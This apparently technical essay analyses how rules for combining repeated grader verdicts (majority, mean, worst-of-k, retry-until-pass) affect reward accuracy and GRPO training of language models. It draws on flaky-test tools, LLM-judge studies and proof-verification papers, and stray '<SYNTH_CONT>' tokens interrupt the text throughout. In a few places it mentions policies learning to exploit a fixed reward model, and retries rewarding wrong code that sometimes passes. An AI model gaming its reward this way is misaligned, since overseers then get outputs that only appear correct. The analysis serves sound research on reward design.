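Many test tools retry failures automatically. The *flag cheatsheet* for Bazel, Google's build system, describes an option that retries a failed test up to a set number of times and marks it as flaky if it needed more than one attempt. nextest, a test runner for Rust, also passes a test that fails once and then succeeds, and prints "FLAKY 2/3" beside it when up to three attempts are allowed.

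Retrying makes sense in ordinary software development, where most changes are sound and a false failure can hold up a whole team. By the calculation above, it is the best rule for the strict grader when more than 97% of outputs are correct. In training, the share of correct outputs is usually far lower, and retries then mostly help wrong outputs pass.

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 outputs, 200 of them correct, and the strict grader retries any output that fails, up to three attempts in total. The first run passes 190 correct outputs and 80 wrong ones, leaving 10 correct and 720 wrong outputs to retry. The retries pass almost all of the 10 correct outputs, but also about 137 of the wrong ones, so 93% of the extra passes are false. The grader never rechecks the 80 wrong outputs that passed the first time.

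The same trade-off arises when doctors repeat a screening test and act on any positive result. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* works through an example with a stool test for bowel cancer. One test detects 90% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 9.9% of healthy people. If the results are independent, two tests detect 99% of cancers but give a false alarm for 18.9% of healthy people. (The 90% figure comes from only ten cancer cases.)

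Retry-until-pass also amplifies small increases in a wrong output's chance of passing. If that chance rises from 1% to 2%, the output's average reward with three attempts rises from 0.030 to 0.059, roughly three times the gain from a single run. Under worst-of-3, the gain is less than 0.00001. Over many training steps, retries could favour wrong code that occasionally passes the tests.

If the log keeps only the final verdict, retries also distort estimates of q. A wrong output whose true pass probability is 10% would appear to pass 27% of the time. If the log keeps every attempt, the team can at least use the first verdict as an ordinary single run.

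Hidden retries can also undo a stricter rule. Suppose a team uses worst-of-3, but each of its three runs quietly retries failures up to twice. The lenient grader's false-pass rate is then 82% instead of 21.6%, and a patch that works 70% of the time gets an average reward of 0.92 instead of 0.34. (These figures treat each attempt as a fresh run of the whole grader. Tools that retry each failed test separately can let even more outputs through.)

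Testo lets users combine the two features in a similar way. One of its examples requires at least four passes in five runs but retries a failed set, for up to three sets in total. An output that passes half its runs has a 19% chance of passing one set, but a 46% chance of passing at least one of three.

A training team should therefore turn off automatic retries inside the grader and set a fixed number of runs. Bazel has a separate option for setting that number, `--runs_per_test`. MongoDB's *Retry Bazel Test only when it times out in the merge queue* limits retries of the company's own tests to timeouts, because other retries could hide a real bug. Even that may be too broad for training, since the patch itself may cause the timeout. It is safer to replace only runs that failed because of the infrastructure, and to record each replacement.

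### Correlated runs and stable errors

Correlation between runs moves every rule closer to a single run. The beta-binomial model, here with a separate q drawn for each output, shows by how much. The correlation ρ is 0 if every output in a class has the same q, and 1 if each output either always passes or always fails. For the strict grader with three runs, the model gives:

| Correlation (ρ) | Majority-of-3: false failures and false passes | Worst-of-3: false failures and false passes | Retry-until-pass: false failures and false passes |
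|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% and 2.8% | 14.3% and 0.1% | 0.01% and 27.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% and 4.7% | 13.0% and 0.5% | 0.2% and 24.8% |
| 0.5 | 4.3% and 8.8% | 8.9% and 3.9% | 1.8% and 17.4% |
| 1 | 5% and 10% | 5% and 10% | 5% and 10% |

Correlation removes most of the benefit of majority voting, but it also reduces the drawbacks of the other two rules. It can also change which threshold is best. For this grader, majority-of-3 has a much higher J than worst-of-3 when runs are independent, but when ρ is 0.5, worst-of-3 has a slightly higher J, at 0.872 against 0.869. *Robust Cooperative Spectrum Sensing for Disaster Relief Networks in Correlated Environments* (2009) similarly sets the threshold for a group of detectors from their accuracy, the correlation between their decisions and the false-alarm rate that the designer will accept.

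Repeated verdicts from a language-model judge can be highly correlated. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) sampled the same judges several times at a temperature of 0.7 and took majority votes on pairs of answers. On LLMBar, a benchmark for judges, the correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

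Yang and colleagues also checked how well the beta model predicts the accuracy of a majority vote. When they assumed the votes were independent, the typical error was 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on a second benchmark. When they used the measured correlation, the errors fell to 0.8 and 0.4 points. A team planning to use majority voting can therefore measure ρ on a small labelled sample and realistically estimate the benefit before adding extra runs to training.

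Runs can also be correlated because they share a machine. In the earlier example, half the machines in a cluster always pass a patch and half always fail it. Three runs on one machine would agree, so every rule would reward the patch half the time. If each run used a separately chosen machine, worst-of-3 would reward the patch one time in eight and retry-until-pass seven times in eight, while majority-of-3 would still reward it half the time. Spreading runs across machines makes them independent, but it also makes the choice of rule matter more.

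No rule removes stable errors, because q is 0 or 1 for those outputs. Suppose the strict grader always passes 4% of wrong outputs and passes the rest 6.25% of the time, which again gives an overall false-pass rate of 10%. Majority-of-3 reduces that rate to 5.1% and worst-of-3 reduces it to 4.0%, but even a hundred runs would not bring it below 4%.

Making a judge more consistent can turn random errors into stable ones. When Feng and colleagues lowered the temperature of a Qwen judge from 1 to 0, the chance that two calls with the same prompt would disagree fell from 35% to 0.6%. But their measure of how much the verdicts depended on the wording of the judge's instructions rose nearly fivefold, from 0.011 to 0.054. At a temperature of 0, majority-of-3 with one fixed prompt would therefore add almost nothing, since the judge would repeat whatever verdict that wording produced.

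One possible remedy is to pick the wording for each run at random from a set of equivalent instructions. Errors that depend on the wording then vary between runs, so the choice of m can affect them. However, a majority vote helps only if most wordings lead the judge to the correct verdict.

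## What experiments show about the rules

Most direct comparisons of the rules use language-model judges, and most measure grading accuracy, meaning how well the verdicts match known labels on a fixed set of outputs. Only a few also train a policy with the resulting rewards.

### Majority voting and worst-of-k on proofs

The clearest comparison, in *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions*, measures grading accuracy. Language models checked 300 written proofs from IMO-GradingBench, a collection of solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Human experts had marked each proof out of seven, and only proofs with full marks counted as correct. The models ran at a temperature of 1, so repeated checks of the same proof could differ.

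The score was the harmonic mean of two shares, the correct proofs that pass (a) and the flawed proofs that fail (b):

balanced F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

As the number of checks per proof grew, the score rose steadily under worst-of-k but hardly changed under majority voting. The researchers left majority voting out of their later experiments, so they compared the two rules on only this one dataset.

The result fits the condition for majority voting to help, since a judge that usually misses a proof's error will be wrong in most of its votes. If a judge finds a subtle error on one reading in five, then over five independent readings a majority vote would reject the proof only 6% of the time, while worst-of-5 would reject it 67% of the time. Worst-of-k is a bad rule if the judge often invents errors, but the paper argues that current models rarely do, because they usually reason soundly before reporting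 one.

Many of the paper's other results come from a method that splits the proof instead of simply rerunning the grader. The judge first checks the whole proof, then focuses on each half, then on each quarter, and the method rejects the proof as soon as any check finds an error. On the same 300 proofs, a single check by GPT-5-mini passed 92% of correct proofs and about 32% of flawed ones. With up to seven checks, those rates fell to 86% and 16%, which raises J from about 0.60 to 0.70. Some of that gain may come from closer reading, so it can't be credited to worst-of-k alone.

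Repeated checks of the whole proof also improved with more runs, both for GPT-5-mini and for the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B. This held on two more datasets, Hard2Verify, which has 200 competition solutions labelled by people, and QiuZhen-Bench, which has university-level problems labelled by GPT-5. Splitting the proof gave better results than repeatedly checking the whole proof.

The researchers also put both methods into a system in which Gemini 3 Pro wrote, checked and revised its own solutions to the six problems of the 2025 IMO. The system scored 13 of 42 points without checking, 17 with twelve checks of the whole proof and 22 with split checks. Nearly all of the improvement from whole-proof checks came on one problem, where the score rose from 0 to 6, while the score on another fell by two. Six problems are too few to rank the methods.

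### When the label is wrong

A stricter rule rejects more proofs that the dataset labels correct, and these rejections count as false failures. The researchers read up to 20 such rejections by each of four judges, all from the method that splits the proof, to check whether the reported errors were real.

| Judge | Rejections reviewed | No real error | Minor error | Critical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
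| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

In 42 of 50 cases, the three stronger judges had found a real error that the human markers missed, and in 27 of those the error was serious enough to invalidate the proof. For the small Qwen model, 18 of 20 rejections had no basis. Worst-of-k therefore suits a judge whose objections are usually sound, and reading a few dozen of its rejections is an easy way to check this.

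The labels also affect the measured error rates. If the 20 cases for GPT-5-mini are typical, half of its apparent false failures were correct rejections, and its actual false-failure rate is nearer 8% than 14%. But the review looked only at rejected proofs. Some proofs that both the judge and the markers accepted may also be flawed, which would raise the false-pass rate.

### More errors found, more false alarms

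Barkallah and colleagues measured grading accuracy under the same all-must-accept rule, but counted the individual errors a judge reported. They compared a judge that reads the proof directly with Pseudo-Formalization, in which a language model rewrites the proof as separate modules, each with its own premises and conclusion, and checks them one at a time. A further model call decides which reported errors matter.

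They measure recall, the share of real errors that the judge finds, and precision, the share of its reported errors that are real. As k grows, recall tends to rise and precision to fall. The same happens when the lenient grader from the previous section, which fails 5% of correct outputs and 40% of wrong ones, judges whole proofs. With 500 correct and 500 flawed proofs, one run rejects 200 flawed and 25 correct ones, so recall is 40% and precision is 89%. Worst-of-8 raises recall to 98%, but it also rejects 168 correct proofs, so precision falls to 75%.

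Precision also depends on how many proofs are flawed. If only 100 of the 1,000 were flawed, the precision of worst-of-8 would be about 24%, even with both of the grader's error rates unchanged. A precision figure from a benchmark therefore doesn't apply to a policy that makes mistakes more or less often.

On Hard2Verify, eight runs of either method found around 90% of the incorrect steps, and Pseudo-Formalization mistakenly flagged 28% fewer correct steps. A second test used 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected an error. Even with eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors and reported several other supposed errors per paper, some of which may have been real errors that the authors never mentioned.

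Extra runs helped much less on the hardest test, which uses 16 research-level proofs by AI systems in which expert referees identified 24 errors. The direct judge found 54% of the errors in one run, and running it again added almost nothing. Extra runs raised Pseudo-Formalization from 66% to 71%, or about one more error. The judge here was GPT-5.5, a stronger model than in the other two tests. It seems to have missed the same errors on every run, which would make those misses stable errors.

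In the first two tests, each run of Pseudo-Formalization rewrote the proof again, so its verdicts could vary for that reason too. In the third, all runs used the same rewritten version.

### Softer versions of worst-of-k

With plain worst-of-k, one mistaken objection is enough to fail a correct proof. Two systems still search for errors but add a way to overrule mistaken objections.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a model that writes proofs and a verifier that scores them 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). To label new proofs automatically, they use this rule:

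1. The verifier analyses the proof n times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a problem, the system checks that report m times. The report counts as valid if a majority of the checks confirm it.
3. If at least k of the analyses that gave the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis contains a valid problem, the proof gets a 1.
5. In any other case, the system discards the proof or sends it to human experts.

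The rule uses worst-of-n to find problems and a majority vote to confirm them. Shao and colleagues argue that confirming a reported problem is easier than finding one, so a majority vote is more likely to be right at that step.

A simplified calculation for the same lenient grader, with pass or fail verdicts and eight analyses per proof, shows how much the second check could help. It assumes that the majority check confirms 90% of real problems and 10% of false ones, and that all errors are independent.

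| Rule | Correct proofs that fail | Flawed proofs that pass | Correct proofs set aside | Flawed proofs set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-of-8 | 34% | 1.7% | 0 | 0 |
| One confirmed report needed | 3.9% | 2.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Two confirmed reports needed | 0.07% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 13% |

Confirmation removes most false failures and lets through only slightly more flawed proofs. Requiring two confirmed reports nearly eliminates the remaining false failures but leaves 13% of flawed proofs without a verdict. That is acceptable when collecting labels, because the system can skip a difficult proof, but a training step needs either a reward for every output or a policy for leaving some out. Confirmation would help less if the checks tended to repeat the verifier's misunderstandings.

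In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment, but did not compare the procedure with plain worst-of-n or a majority vote. The labels were training data for the verifier. The proof-writing model's reward depended on the verifier's score for the proof and on how accurately the model had assessed its own work.

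The same project used other rules for other purposes. It measured the quality of finished proofs by a majority of 8 or 32 analyses, and chose which proofs to improve by the mean of 64. When searching for a solution to a hard problem, it stopped early only if a proof passed all 64 checks. Under that rule, a correct proof that passes 99% of single checks has only a 53% chance of passing all 64. This strictness is workable in a search because a rejected proof goes back for more work, whereas in training the rejection would become the reward.

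In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025), a verifier lists a proof's critical errors and gaps in justification. An optional second step reviews the list and deletes mistaken items. The model that wrote the proof then revises it, and if it disagrees with an objection, it can rewrite the passage to clarify the argument. Once a proof seems ready, the verifier runs five times, and the system accepts the proof only if it passes every time.

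The final decision is ordinary worst-of-5. The system is more forgiving than that rule alone because a mistaken objection usually leads to another round of revision instead of rejection of the solution. Only the five final checks are reruns on the same output, because the solution can change between rounds.

Repeated rounds also give flawed solutions more chances to pass. A flawed proof that passes 60% of single checks has an 8% chance of passing five in a row. If revision never fixed the flaw and the system ran ten rounds, it would accept the proof at least once about 56% of the time. A team that puts a strict rule inside a loop should therefore measure false passes for the whole loop.

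With each of three models, the pipeline solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO. Without it, the same models scored between 21% and 38% when they picked the best of 32 attempts. Huang and Yang did not measure the verifier itself, but they report from long use that it seldom misses critical errors and sometimes objects to steps that any mathematician would accept. Their result shows that the whole pipeline works, but not how much of the improvement comes from requiring five passes.

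### Averaging several verdicts

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested how averaging affects grading accuracy on 1,753 examples from RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a judge must pick the best of four answers. The judge scored each answer from 1 to 10, and a choice counted as correct only if the right answer scored higher than the other three.

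Averaging eight scores instead of using one raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 72.3% to 82.7%. The smallest model tested, GPT-5.4 nano, gained 19 points. About 70% of the improvement came with the first three scores. Averaging also helped at a temperature of 0, where GPT-5.4 went from 72.5% to 77.1%, because its scores still varied between calls.

Much of this improvement comes from breaking ties. With one score per answer, GPT-5.4 produced ties in 20.4% of examples, and every tie counted as wrong. Using eight scores per answer reduced ties to 4.5%. If a tie means that two or more answers shared the top score, the share of examples in which a wrong answer won outright rose from about 8% to 14%. If each of the original ties was between the right answer and one other, a coin flip could have raised accuracy to as much as 82% with no extra scores.

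Averaging scores from 1 to 10 also differs from averaging passes and failures, because a single score already carries more detail than a pass-or-fail verdict. Lail and Markham's results support averaging several scores instead of using just one. They did not test majority voting or worst-of-8, so their results don't show how averaging compares with those rules.

*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) trained policies on repeated yes-or-no verdicts. In its main experiments, a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered questions, and a stronger model estimated the probability that it had written each answer itself. GRPO then rewarded the small model for being mistaken for the stronger one. In a variant with GPT-5 Mini, which was available only as a closed model that returned text, the researchers asked for a verdict ten times per answer. If m of the ten verdicts were yes, the reward was

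log((m + 1) / 12)

This is close to the logarithm of mean-of-10. The added constants prevent a logarithm of zero. The logarithm also makes early votes count for more. Going from no votes to one adds 0.69 to the reward, while going from nine to ten adds only 0.10.

| Task | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 57.9% | 71.2% |
| KodCode (Python programs) | 38.8% | 45.7% |
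| Spider (database queries) | 47.9% | 63.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 55.7% | 33.1% |

Accuracy on GSM8K fell because the policy began writing its final answers in a mathematical notation that the accuracy test did not accept, and the reward did not discourage this. Averaging had little to do with the fall. GPT-5 Mini had also labeled 85% of the answers as its own from the start, so the reward had little room to rise.

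The experiment shows that a policy can learn from an average of ten verdicts, even when the judge assesses authorship rather than correctness. It used one training run per task and had no matching run with a single verdict or a majority vote.

A smaller pilot in the same study comes closer to comparing the rules. DeepSeek V4 Flash can report the probability it gives to each verdict. Using that probability as the reward roughly approximates mean-of-k with a very large k, and giving a reward of 1 whenever it exceeds one half approximates majority-of-k. After a short training run on two tasks, accuracy rose by an average of 9.0 percentage points with the probability and 7.3 with the yes-or-no reward. The probability did better on GSM8K (17.7 against 11.7) and worse on KodCode (0.3 against 3.0). With one run per setting and a standard error of about two points on each average, the difference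 between the averages could easily be chance. Using the logarithm of the probability as the reward gave the largest average gain, 13.3 points.

### Five judges in place of one

The most direct comparison of combining rules on trained policies uses different judges rather than reruns. *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trained one model, Qwen3-8B, both to answer questions and to write rubrics (lists of weighted criteria) for scoring the answers. GRPO trained the two abilities in alternation, and a small fixed judge, Qwen3-1.7B, applied the rubrics. The model received a higher reward for a rubric that led the judge to score a preferred answer well above a worse one. The preferred answer usually came from the current policy and the worse one from an earlier version.

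The comparison replaced the single judge with five small models from four families and combined their scores in several ways. The table gives the trained policy's average over twelve benchmarks.

| How the judges' scores were combined | Policy's average score |
|---|---|
| One judge | 69.3% |
| Share of judges preferring the better answer, minus a penalty for disagreement | 67.7% |
| Mean score | 67.3% |
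| Mean score gap, plus a bonus for valid formatting | 66.4% |
| Majority vote | 66.2% |
| Mean score gap, plus bonuses for formatting and agreement | 66.2% |

The single judge beat every combination. Li and colleagues suggest that the five judges used the scale differently, so combining their scores made good and bad answers harder to tell apart. Suppose a careful judge gives a good answer 0.62 and a bad one 0.58, while a careless judge gives them 0.2 and 0.9. The mean scores are 0.41 and 0.74, and the bad answer wins because the careless judge uses more of the scale. A majority vote avoids this problem, but it did no better in this experiment.

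Reruns of one judge cannot cause such a mismatch, because every run has the same q for a given output. Five different judges each have their own q, and the average of their verdicts approaches the mean of those values. Averaging them in effect creates a new grader, which has its own stable errors and may be better or worse than the one it replaced. The *EvoLM* result is therefore evidence about choosing judges, and doesn't show that mean-of-5 or majority-of-5 would hurt when all five verdicts come from the same judge.

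The result needs some caution even as evidence about panels. Three of the five judges had only about a billion parameters, so the panel may have been weaker than the single judge. In separate runs that each used a single judge of a different size, the policy scored between 66.5% and 69.0%, a range almost as wide as the gap between one judge and five. The formulas for the combinations that reward agreement or formatting also apply to the rubric writer's reward, so they would have affected the policy's answers partly through the rubrics.

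The panels improved grading accuracy in some tests. On the JudgeBench benchmark, the rubrics trained with the disagreement penalty raised the accuracy of a new judge, OLMo-3-7B, from 40.2% to 46.2%. But the policy from that run was worse than the one trained with a single judge.

The mismatch was even larger for a conventional reward model, which scores each answer without a rubric. It reached 86.4% on RewardBench 2, compared with 46.0% for *EvoLM*'s rubrics and judge, but the policy trained on its scores averaged 59.7%, the lowest in the main comparison. Li and colleagues attribute this to the policy learning to exploit a fixed scorer. A rule that makes a judge more accurate on a benchmark may therefore fail to produce a better policy, so the proof-checking results above can't show which rule to train with.

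### Test suites in training

There is very little evidence on how these rules affect training when the grader is a test suite. None of the studies described here trained policies on test-suite rewards and varied only whether the reward was the mean, the majority or the worst of several runs. The KodCode and Spider results don't address this question, because a language model gave the rewards and the tests only measured accuracy afterwards.

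The results for proof judges probably don't transfer to test suites. Worst-of-k helps with judges because another reading may catch an error that the first one missed. But a test suite that never checks part of a feature will miss the same bug on every run. Suppose a suite always passes 10% of wrong patches and randomly fails 1% of runs on correct ones. Worst-of-3 and majority-of-3 both leave false passes at 10%, but worst-of-3 raises false failures to about 3%, while majority-of-3 cuts them to about 0.03%.

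The case for worst-of-k is stronger when wrong patches pass only some of the time, as with a race condition. When nearly all verdicts are stable, the choice of rule may not matter. Policies trained under the three rules would probably be indistinguishable with a grader as steady as the one in Ding and colleagues' regrading.

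## What each rule does to group-relative advantages

GRPO uses a reward only after comparing it with the others in its group, so the same false failure can do little harm in one group and a lot in another. A rule's error rates therefore don't fully determine how well it trains a policy.

### The gap between correct and wrong outputs

Suppose a share π of the policy's outputs for a task are correct, and that correct outputs pass with probability g and wrong ones with probability b. Over a large group, the mean reward is

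m = πg + (1−π)b

On average, a correct output's reward is (1−π)(g−b) above this mean and a wrong output's is π(g−b) below it. GRPO divides both by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards. Since g−b is Youden's index J, the average advantage is (1−π)J/σ for a correct output and −πJ/σ for a wrong one. The gap between them is therefore

J/σ

Rad and colleagues derive this for single pass-or-fail verdicts, where σ = √(m(1−m)). If J is negative, the gap is also negative, and training makes wrong outputs more likely. In variants of GRPO that leave out the division, the gap is J.

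The same argument works for combined verdicts, with J and σ taken from the combined reward. For mean-of-k, when q is constant among correct outputs and among wrong ones,

σ² = π(1−π)J² + [πg(1−g) + (1−π)b(1−b)] / k

The first term comes from real differences in correctness, and only the second, which comes from luck, shrinks with more runs. The table applies this to the strict and lenient graders from earlier, assuming that half the outputs are correct. Both graders fail 5% of correct outputs, but the strict one passes 10% of wrong outputs and the lenient one passes 60%.

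| Rule | J, strict | J/σ, strict | J, lenient | J/σ, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.850 | 1.70 | 0.350 | 0.84 |
| Mean-of-3 | 0.850 | 1.88 | 0.350 | 1.25 |
| Majority-of-3 | 0.965 | 1.93 | 0.345 | 0.90 |
| Worst-of-3 | 0.856 | 1.73 | 0.641 | 1.29 |
| Retry-until-pass, up to 3 | 0.729 | 1.51 | 0.064 | 0.36 |

A perfect grader would have a gap of 2. Mean-of-3 has the same J as a single run, but its gap is larger because averaging reduces σ. With the lenient grader, mean-of-3's gap is almost as large as worst-of-3's, even though worst-of-3's J is nearly twice as high.

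The larger gap is a real improvement because the advantages always have a variance of 1 after division by the standard deviation, so correctness explains more of the variance and luck less. With the lenient grader, correctness explains 18% of the variance after one run, 39% under mean-of-3 and 41% under worst-of-3.

### How false failures slow the final stage

Rad and colleagues also work out how fast a policy improves. In their simplest model, the policy chooses between one correct answer and one wrong one. If p is the probability of the wrong answer, η the learning rate and t the number of training steps, then

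dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1−p)²

Learning is slow when p is near 0 or 1, because almost all outputs are then alike and there is little to compare.

Late in training, p is small. If correct outputs always pass, nearly every reward is 1 and σ shrinks along with p, to about √(Jp). Dividing by this ever smaller number magnifies the penalty on the few wrong outputs that remain, and p falls as

4 / (η²Jt²)

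If correct outputs fail with probability δ, σ can't shrink below √(δ(1−δ)), so the magnification stops and p falls only as

√(δ(1−δ)) / (ηJt)

If a policy's remaining errors fall as 1/t², where t is the number of steps, cutting them tenfold takes about 3.2 times as many steps, compared with ten times as many if they fall as 1/t. The rate slows from 1/t² to 1/t when wrong outputs become about as rare as false failures.

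Suppose a grader fails 2% of correct outputs per run and never passes wrong ones. Majority-of-3 lowers the false-failure rate to 0.12%. According to the formula, long training with majority-of-3 would leave about a quarter as many errors as training with a single grading run per output. Mean-of-3 would leave a little under 60% as many errors as single grading, and worst-of-3 would leave about 75% more than single grading.

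However, these formulas describe very large groups. In a group of eight, no advantage can be lower than −√7, or −2.65, which limits the magnification even with a perfect grader. Once wrong outputs are very rare, the average gap is 2.65 with no false failures and 2.52 with 2% false failures. Errors then fall as 1/t in both cases, and the false failures slow the decline by only about 5%. In groups this small, false failures do harm mainly by adding noise to the updates.

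### Training with deliberately wrong verdicts

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with a group size of eight, randomly changing verdicts at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times, with two passes through the data per run. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| False passes | False failures | J | Solved after training |
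|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 70% | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% |

The sign of J mattered as predicted. The policy barely improved with J at zero and lost almost all its ability with J slightly below zero.

The paper presents the two results at J = 0.3 as support for the 1/t² and 1/t formulas, but the results go against them, since the grader with no false failures produced the worse policy. Both policies were also far from the final stage that the formulas describe. The gap J/σ explains the results better. When few outputs are correct, a grader that makes only false failures passes very few of them, so σ is small. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, its gap is 1.56, compared with 0.68 for the grader that makes only false passes. In groups of eight the difference is smaller, 0.75 against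 0.60, because the grader that makes only false failures gives many groups uniform verdicts.

Rad and colleagues predict that noise with a positive J slows training but doesn't change where it ends. Their experiments made only two passes through the data, which is too few to check this. They also had no KL penalty, a common training term that discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that with a fixed KL penalty, noisy rewards lower the final accuracy, because the weakened reward moves the policy less far. A team that uses a KL penalty therefore can't rely on longer training to make up for a noisy grader.

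### Eight correct outputs

Noise does the most harm in groups whose outputs should all get the same verdict. For example, a grader might fail each of eight correct outputs in 2% of runs. If it grades each output once, all eight pass 85.1% of the time, so every advantage is zero and the policy rightly learns nothing from the comparison. In the other 14.9% of groups, at least one output fails.

Usually it is exactly one. The mean reward is then 7/8 and the standard deviation is √7/8, or 0.33. The unlucky output gets an advantage of −2.65 and each of the other seven gets +0.38, although all eight are equally good. (Software that calculates the standard deviation with seven instead of eight in the denominator gives −2.47.)

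Majority-of-3 makes only 0.9% of groups non-uniform, while worst-of-3 makes 38% non-uniform. Mean-of-3 also makes 38% non-uniform, because a single failure in the 24 runs makes the rewards unequal.

Under mean-of-3, an output that fails one run still gets 2/3, but its advantage is −2.65, the same as under the other rules. This is because its reward is 7/24 below the group's mean, a third of the shortfall there, and the standard deviation it is divided by is also a third as large, at 0.11. The lowest output's advantage is −2.65 whenever the other seven have equal rewards, however small the difference.

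Without the division, mean-of-3 behaves as expected, and the unlucky output's advantage is −0.29 instead of −0.875. The last two columns of the table show the average squared advantage as a multiple of its value for one run. This average is all noise because the outputs don't differ in quality.

| Rule | Non-uniform groups | Advantage of a lone low output, with division | Without division | Noise, with division | Noise, without division |
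|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 14.9% | −2.65 | −0.875 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean-of-3 | 38% | −2.65 | −0.29 (one failed run) | 2.6 | 0.33 |
| Majority-of-3 | 0.9% | −2.65 | −0.875 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Worst-of-3 | 38% | −2.65 | −0.875 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Retry-until-pass, up to 3 | 0.006% | −2.65 | −0.875 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |

In standard GRPO, then, grading these outputs three times and averaging adds 2.6 times as much noise as grading them once.

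If all eight outputs are equally likely to flake, the noise averages out over many groups. It doesn't average out when one kind of output flakes more often. Suppose seven outputs always pass, while the eighth is a correct but slow solution that exceeds the time limit in 10% of runs. With one run, the slow solution's average advantage is −0.26. Under mean-of-3 it is −0.72 and under mean-of-10 it is −1.72, since more runs make it more likely that at least one fails. Averaging more runs therefore pushes the policy harder to avoid slow solutions. Under majority-of-3 the average advantage is only −0.07. Without dividing by the group's standard deviation, it would be −0.09 under the mean for any number of runs.

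Mean-of-k works much better in groups that contain real differences. Suppose four outputs are correct and four are wrong, and one correct output fails one run. If that was its only run, its advantage is −0.77, the same as that of the wrong outputs. Under mean-of-3, its advantage stays positive at +0.44, compared with +1.15 for the other correct outputs and −0.98 for the wrong ones.

When every output in a group is wrong, the noise comes from false passes. The strict grader passes 10% of wrong outputs, so grading each output once makes 57% of these groups non-uniform. If only one output passes, it gets an advantage of +2.65. The share of non-uniform groups rises to 92% under both mean-of-3 and retry-until-pass, and falls to 20% under majority-of-3 and 0.8% under worst-of-3. Of these rules, worst-of-3 is the safest on tasks the policy never solves, and retry-until-pass is the safest on tasks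 it always solves. Only majority-of-3 reduces the noise in both cases.

### Changing the divisor

Dividing by a group's standard deviation causes trouble with averaged rewards because the standard deviation can be very small. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this in a system that recommends films, books and music, comparing the model's suggestions with those of several people who had answered the same request online. When rewards are 0 or 1, a group of eight whose rewards aren't all equal has a standard deviation between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it changes the relative weight of two groups by a factor of at most 1.51. When the reward is an average over n people, the division can magnify one person's vote n times, so a suggestion that one person in 40 made can get the same advantage as one that all 40 made.

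The disagreement in that study came from legitimate differences in taste rather than grading noise, but the arithmetic is the same for mean-of-k. In one run with averaged rewards, training became unstable after about 850 steps, and the policy's KL distance from its starting point rose from 0.6 to 47. With better control of list length, a different model trained as well on averaged rewards as on rewards of 0 or 1. Li and colleagues therefore describe the magnification as a worst case, not a typical outcome.

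One remedy is to divide by a standard deviation calculated over the whole batch of groups, so that one flaky verdict in an otherwise uniform group doesn't determine the divisor by itself. Averaged rewards kept improving the recommendation model under this method. However, dividing within each group gave better results for the smallest model tested.

### Filters that skip uniform groups

Some versions of GRPO discard uniform groups and may draw new ones to fill the batch. This filter loses nothing useful, but it keeps every group that is non-uniform only because of a flaky verdict. As a policy improves, such groups can make up much of the remaining data.

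Suppose the policy always solves some of its tasks and gives a real mixture of correct and wrong outputs on the rest. With the same 2% false-failure rate, and assuming that every real mixture gets through the filter, the share of retained groups that contain only noise is:

| Tasks the policy always solves | One run | Mean-of-3 or worst-of-3 | Majority-of-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18% | 37% | 1.4% |
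| 90% | 57% | 78% | 8% |

The filter doesn't change the proportion of noise in the non-uniform groups. But when it refills the batch, each update includes more noise as well as more real comparisons.

A team that uses mean-of-k could avoid much of this by filtering on the majority verdicts while using the means as rewards. In the eight-output example, a single failed run would leave the majority verdicts uniform, so the filter would drop the group. Requiring a minimum standard deviation of the rewards would work similarly. Under mean-of-3, one failed run gives 0.11, while one output that fails every run gives 0.33. A cutoff of 0.2 would separate the two, though it would also drop groups in which one output really is slightly less reliable than the others.

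### Single outputs and whole groups

An error that affects every output in a group does less damage than one that affects a single output. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested this in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, using short Python problems with three tests each and rewarding the share of tests passed. They reversed 10% of the test results in four patterns, then evaluated the trained policies using correct test results.

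| What the researchers reversed | Final score, Qwen3 8B | Final score, GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Every result in a group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All of one output's results | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Single results | 0.852 | 0.864 |

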